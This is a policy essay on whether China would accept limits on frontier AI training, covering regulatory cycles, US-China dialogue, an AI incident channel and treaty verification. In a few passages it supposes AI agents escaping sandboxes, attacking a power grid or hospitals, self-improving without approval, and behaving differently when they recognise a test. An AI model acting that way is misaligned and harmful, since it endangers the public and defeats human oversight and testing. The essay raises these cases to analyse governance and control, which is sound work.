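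After DeepSeek's success, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. These controls could slow DeepSeek's work a little by cutting its researchers off from foreign colleagues and money. But they seem intended to stop valuable knowledge from leaving China, which would make little sense if the authorities wanted the work to slow down.

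Since the study appeared, Beijing has continued to promote AI while regulating particular uses of it. In August 2025 it published a detailed plan for carrying out AI Plus. It then began enforcing its labelling rules and, in 2026, told local governments to protect jobs when they adopt AI. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI services. The University of Cologne describes these as the world's first national rules dedicated to such services, and says Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as a risk in its own right. Growth was weak throughout this period, so economic trouble no longer seems to prevent new rules. But none of these measures has harmed AI companies the way the 2021 campaign harmed the platforms.

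### Why regulation swings from lax to harsh

Angela Huyue Zhang offers a different explanation for the swings, based on how information moves through the Chinese government. Top leaders have great power but little time or technical knowledge, so they leave most decisions to specialised regulators. When the leadership is promoting an industry, regulators hesitate to act against it, and companies lobby them to hold back. Censorship keeps the public from complaining loudly. Problems therefore grow until they threaten social stability, and the leadership steps in. Every agency then tries to prove its loyalty by being strict, and few courts restrain the agencies.

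Zhang compares the result to "bang-bang control" in engineering, in which a controller can only switch abruptly between two states. A heater with no setting between off and full power works this way, so it often leaves the room too cold or too hot.

In her 2024 article, Zhang argued that AI was in the lax phase. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to restrain them, and American chip controls have reduced that desire further. She thought AI's harms had not yet become an immediate threat to stability, but warned that lenient rules could allow accidents or even disasters. If one happened, her theory would predict a sudden crackdown, perhaps harsher than the danger required.

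Beijing's current support for AI is weak evidence of its future policy. In early 2020 few investors expected the government to stop Ant from listing. A major cyberattack by a Chinese AI agent might change AI policy within days.

But her account fits AI less well than it fits the platforms. The CAC proposed rules for chatbots less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, without waiting for a crisis. Zhang Linghan's China Daily essay *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) presents this as China's normal method, in which regulators respond quickly to specific problems. Angela Huyue Zhang answers that the early rules gave the public little protection and mainly signalled support for the industry. Both may be right, because officials act early when AI threatens censorship and tend to be slower about other dangers.

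A crackdown after an accident would also differ from the slowdown Tegmark has in mind. It would come too late if the accident was an AI that nobody could recapture. Officials might suspend products or punish one company without limiting training. The platform campaign also suggests that they could ease the crackdown within a year or two if growth suffered.

### Which sectors paid?

The Party has been most willing to sacrifice what it could do without.

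| Policy | Could the Party do without the sector? | Was it decisive in rivalry with the United States? | Time until the first easing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform campaign | No, but it wanted the companies under closer control | Only partly, through their AI and cloud businesses | 16 months |
| Tutoring ban | Yes | No | Two to three years, never formally |
| Cryptocurrency ban | Yes | No | No easing after more than five years |
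| Zero-Covid | No, it affected the whole economy | Officials tried to protect key industries | Almost three years |

Apart from zero-Covid, the restrictions lasted longest in the industries the Party had least use for. Frontier AI is among those it has most use for, since Chen Yixin calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition. Four cases cannot prove a rule, but they give little reason to expect a long, voluntary halt to training.

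The platform campaign may nevertheless have slowed Chinese AI by accident. Alibaba and Baidu were developing AI chips and models when it began, and a company facing investigations and a falling share price has less money and attention for research. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up in AI and that strict rules would therefore do no great harm. They loosened the rules after ChatGPT showed that China was still behind. Leaders who wanted slower AI would have had less reason to loosen them.

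Beijing has once restricted the supply of something that frontier AI needs. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The chip was far from Nvidia's best, but Chinese laboratories were short of computing power, so the order could have slowed some of their work. Officials wanted the companies to buy Chinese chips instead. They were apparently willing to accept slower progress for a while so that Washington could not cut off the supply later.

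## How has Beijing answered proposals to slow down?

Rivalry with the United States affects whether slowing down would protect the Party's rule. If China slowed down alone, it would be exposed to American models, the only ones that Chen Yixin names as dangerous. A joint slowdown would help the Party only if it bound American companies and Beijing could tell whether they were complying. In the earlier worked example, racing was the better choice if the chance of American cheating was above one in six.

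### Why the country behind may distrust a slowdown

In late 2026 China was close to the United States in models but well behind in chips. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" on chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has a political interest in saying that export controls work. But if he is roughly right, American companies can do much larger training runs, and the gap in models could widen again.

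Whether a slowdown would keep China behind depends on what it limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the largest American training run uses 10 units of computing power, the largest Chinese run uses 3, and both figures double every year. China is then about 1.7 years behind. The table shows what would happen under different agreements.

| Terms | Largest American run after two years | Largest Chinese run after two years | China's lag |
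|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 12 | 1.7 years |
| Both freeze at today's level | 10 | 3 | Permanent |
| Both grow at half the speed | 20 | 6 | 3.5 years |
| Both accept a ceiling of 12 | 12 | 12 | None |

A freeze would keep China behind, as Chinese critics fear. Slowing both countries by the same proportion would double the time China needs to reach any given American level, even though it sounds fairer. Only a common ceiling would let China catch up, so Washington would be least likely to offer it. Even under a ceiling, American companies would have more chips left over for running their models, so they could put more AI agents to work on research.

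China has previously accepted a freeze on nuclear testing while far behind the United States. When it signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, it had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. But China kept testing during the negotiations and held its last test that July, presumably because its weapons designers then had the data they needed. It has refused to join talks on limiting the number of warheads, arguing that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals. If Beijing treats AI the same way, it will be most willing to accept a limit just after Chinese laboratories have caught up.

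### The equal right to develop AI

Beijing stated its basic position before anyone in power was proposing a joint slowdown. On 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, Beijing says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI, and disrupting supply chains through technological monopolies. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on levels of risk.

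A common ceiling on AI would be compatible with an equal right to develop it, but a freeze that left one country with three times as much computing power as the other would not be. So the initiative gives Chinese diplomats a reason to reject most limits Washington might offer, without committing them to reject every limit.

To advance these ideas, Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members. By November it had 37, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. The organisation promotes "AI for All" and governance that stops Western companies from monopolising the technology. That agenda would spread AI to more countries, which is a separate matter from slowing the most advanced models.

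### September 2026: "a Cold War playbook"

Chinese state media answered Dario Amodei's proposal within two days. On 13 September the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Party, called it a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI and preserving an American monopoly. The next day China Daily described the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to keep the United States dominant. China Daily also complained, as quoted by CNA, that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, was milder, and asked all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

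In the passages that CNA quotes, both newspapers attack the Americans' motives and China's exclusion, but neither disputes that AI could escape human control. The Global Times even warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. These editorials were written in English for foreign readers and cannot commit the Party to anything, but they suggest that officials wanted to contest the terms of the plan rather than defend racing.

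The suspicion has some basis. Amodei's plan began with companies and democracies, and he had argued publicly for tighter controls on chip exports to China since at least January 2025. American officials also present their country's lead as a safety measure. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that Washington sees a weaker China as part of making AI safe.

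The accusation has a weakness, though, because a slowdown by American companies alone would let China catch up. A slowdown would help the United States keep its lead only if it also bound China or if chip controls held China back in the meantime.

In November, Washington gave Beijing more reason to expect the second of these. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, had just signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied on 16 November that countries should not form closed "small circles" in AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). On the same day, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's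 foreign and commerce ministries objected.

### Talks and an incident channel

While Chinese newspapers were attacking the American companies, the two governments were preparing to talk. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held a dialogue on AI in New York during trade negotiations in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places it under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, but officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Because trade negotiators run the talks, Beijing can easily raise chip controls whenever Washington raises safety.

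Xi then met Trump in Washington on 24 September, where Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI where it was, adding, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Although Trump is a poor source for China's position, his post made his own clear. Xi therefore knew that he could call for safeguards with little risk that the Americans would ask him to accept strict ones.

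The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The two are nearly identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about the systems that Musk and Tegmark fear.

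The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents at an American laboratory escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an attack from the United States and might assume that the American government had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate. With a working channel, Washington could at least explain what had happened and share information to help stop the agents.

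The September texts left the details open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks who would sit at each end, and whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. Beijing would also have to overcome its habit of hiding accidents. It would probably welcome American warnings but be more reluctant to admit that a Chinese model had escaped.

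On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the United Nations, China can expect support from many countries that want more access to AI and have no frontier laboratories to slow down.

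### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, before Trump went to Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he confirmed the plan for an incident channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. He did not list a limit on training among these aims.

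Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan, but it covers the relationship as a whole, not AI specifically. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account contains no specific safety mechanism.

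At the summit, Trump restated his opposition to AI rules, saying that the United States was against "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but accepted that people had to be careful with it.

Bessent reported the most specific result after he returned home, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement.

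| Subject | What the governments had said by late November 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both agreed to it in writing | Any duty to act on what they discuss |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both agreed to it in writing | A published definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent said he expected it | A commitment to withhold a model that fails a test |
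| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent announced it on television | A written text or a way to check |
| AI under human control | Xi called for it | A mechanism |
| Pace of frontier training | Neither proposed a limit | Everything |

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN. American specialists had modest hopes for it. At a discussion in Washington in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries exchange methods for testing whether an AI might escape control, including methods for systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. He said they could do this without binding limits on each other. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations.

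Better tests could still affect the pace of AI development later. If Chinese and American engineers ran the same test and both found that a new model could escape from a sandbox, neither government could dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. Their leaders would still have to decide whether to stop building such models.

### What the army might accept

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to speed up military decisions and act before its adversaries can. An army with that aim would be unlikely to welcome a slowdown unless it believed that the American armed forces were slowing down too, which would be very hard to verify.

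The pledge that Bessent announced would require much less of Beijing. Commanders could use the best AI they have, as long as a person takes part in major decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major or how much human participation would be enough, so an officer who approves a machine's plan in five seconds might satisfy the rule. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not mention limits on military systems.

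A rule of this kind also suits the Party. The army belongs to the Party, and Xi commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. An AI system that could begin an attack by itself might draw him into a war he had not chosen. He had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But two months earlier China had declined to endorse a broader blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. These cases suggest the leadership accepts human control most readily where doing so protects its own authority and leaves the army free to modernise.

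### Was the refusal final?

Beijing's answers can be read as a settled policy of opposing a slowdown, and the record since 2023 is consistent with that reading. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI without suggesting slower progress, and in 2026 his government was pushing AI into every industry. After the September summit, Beijing welcomed talks, warnings and testing, which would let Chinese laboratories continue at full speed.

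However, a government can keep a policy because nobody has offered it a better alternative. Trump opposed limits before, during and after the September summit, so Chinese officials never had to decide whether to accept limits that bound both countries.

Beijing might also have refused in order to win concessions, such as relief from American chip controls. It had good reason to want that relief in November. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new export controls. But Beijing had other things to bargain with. Its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. There is no public sign that it offered to slow AI development in exchange for chips,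 though diplomats would probably make such an offer in private.

The two governments would also find it hard to agree on what China should get in return for slowing down. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese orders for it were few because China was trying to build its own supply. To make a slowdown attractive, Washington would probably have to offer better chips, but these would help China train larger models, which the slowdown was meant to prevent.

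The third interpretation is that Beijing rejected the plan because it excluded China. This best fits the September statements, in which the Global Times, China Daily and the foreign ministry all asked for China to be included. It also explains how Beijing could agree to an AI dialogue with Washington less than two weeks after dismissing Amodei's proposal.

Exclusion does not seem to be the only problem, because Beijing could have proposed a slowdown on its own terms and did not. It had a new international organisation in Shanghai, influence at the United Nations and three meetings with Trump in 2026. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, and for coordination against safety risks in November. He could have proposed a common ceiling on training in either speech. Trump would probably have refused, which would have made China look like the more responsible power.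 Xi passed up this easy opportunity, which suggests that he did not want to risk having a limit on Chinese training taken seriously.

So Beijing's objection to exclusion was probably sincere, but ending the exclusion would not be enough to win its support for a slowdown. In late 2026, its working policy was to discuss AI's dangers without limiting the pace of development. It is unclear whether a serious American offer would have changed that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

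### Chinese support for limits

A few prominent Chinese figures have supported limits that could slow training. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Western scientists in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also wanted governments to register training runs above a certain size or capability. Because laboratories increasingly use AI to build new AI systems, the rule on self-improvement could slow development considerably, depending on how much human approval it required.

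Chinese officials have been vaguer. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The remark leaves open who would press the button and whether it would stop one dangerous system or all frontier training.

Experts close to the government also did not use the Shenzhen summit to argue for limits on AI. Global Times interviewed Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and He Weiwen of a Beijing think tank, and in its report they discuss trade, Taiwan, American technology curbs and the need to carry out existing agreements. The newspaper chose whom to interview and what to print, so its report is better evidence of what the authorities wanted readers to hear than of what Chinese scholars believe.

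### Which limits would suit the Party?

A limit on AI can strengthen or weaken the Party, depending on who can impose and lift it.

| Measure | Likely attraction or objection for the Party | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Permits before public release | Officials already use them | Small |
| Limits on what AI agents may do | Authorities can identify and stop agents | Small, unless the limits cover laboratories' own agents |
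| Registration of large training runs | Officials would know who was building what | Small at first, but it makes later limits possible |
| Halt after a serious incident | The Party would decide when to stop and restart | Potentially large, but temporary |
| Shared tests with the United States | Useful knowledge, with some risk of revealing weaknesses | Small, unless failing a test has consequences |
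| Ceiling agreed by both governments | Acceptable in principle if equal, but hard to verify | Large |
| Ceiling set by foreign countries or companies | Gives outsiders power over China's development | Large |
| Foreign inspectors in laboratories | Gives outsiders access to secrets | Depends on the limits that they enforce |

A domestic halt after an incident may be the most promising of these for someone who wants slower AI. Beijing could order one without trusting Washington, and the Party has suspended whole industries before. If a Chinese AI agent shut down a city's hospitals, the leadership could order every large laboratory to stop work for a month. But it would soon be under pressure to let them restart because of its rivalry with the United States. The incident channel could help, because if both governments learned of the same danger at the same time, each might pause while the other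 did.

Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI laboratories. CNA reports that China has not proposed this and relies instead on state-backed standards and assessments. Foreign monitors would be a particular problem in China, because examining a laboratory's training data might reveal its lists of forbidden subjects, and examining its customers might reveal work for the police or the army. Beijing might find it easier to accept inspectors who only counted chips and measured how much computing the chips did, since they would see much less.

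China accepts some foreign inspections. It has admitted international chemical weapons inspectors hundreds of times under a treaty it helped negotiate, and it has opened some civilian nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But in July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan to study the origins of COVID-19 further, which included auditing laboratories in Wuhan. China seems more willing to admit inspectors under agreed rules that also apply to other countries than to admit inspectors investigating whether it caused a disaster.

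### Would China keep an agreement?

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years through national licensing of powerful AI and an international system of oversight. A treaty to do this can work only if each government can make its own companies and officials obey, and if other governments can check that they do.

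One-party rule would help with the first task. The Party can close an industry without waiting for a legislature, as its crackdown on Bitcoin mining showed, and few Chinese companies would dare challenge it in court. If Xi decided to stop large training runs, the best-known laboratories would probably comply quickly.

It would make the second task much harder. An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could report it to a journalist, a member of Congress or a court, while a Chinese engineer who reported one that way could be imprisoned for revealing state secrets. The Party could also order a company to cheat and forbid its employees to mention it. Beijing would therefore learn about American cheating more easily than Washington would learn about Chinese cheating, although either government could hide a military project. This would lead Washington to insist on inspectors,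 the part of a treaty that the Party would like least.

Local governments might cheat without Beijing's knowledge. They compete for investment, and a mayor may win promotion if a laboratory in the city succeeds. Mayors would therefore have good reason to describe a forbidden training run as ordinary cloud computing.

Something similar happened with CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. China had agreed to stop producing it by 2010 under an international treaty, but scientists later noticed that worldwide emissions were rising. A 2019 paper in *Nature* traced about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, using measurements from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. There is no sign that Beijing had ordered the production, but it had failed to stop the production until foreigners detected the gas.

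A training run needs chips and electricity, though it releases no gas that foreigners can measure. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. They would draw about 40 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Satellite images could reveal a data centre of that size, but not whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from the chips themselves, and the treaty would need a way to find any chips that a local government or company had failed to declare.

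Beijing would have its own doubts about American compliance. Trump had about two years left in office when he met Xi in Shenzhen, and he had withdrawn the United States from agreements on climate change and Iran's nuclear programme. His successor could abandon an AI agreement just as easily. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably insist on the right to resume training as soon as American laboratories did, and might want laboratories to keep their chips and engineers ready in the meantime. That would protect China against American cheating, but it would make the agreement easier for either country to break.
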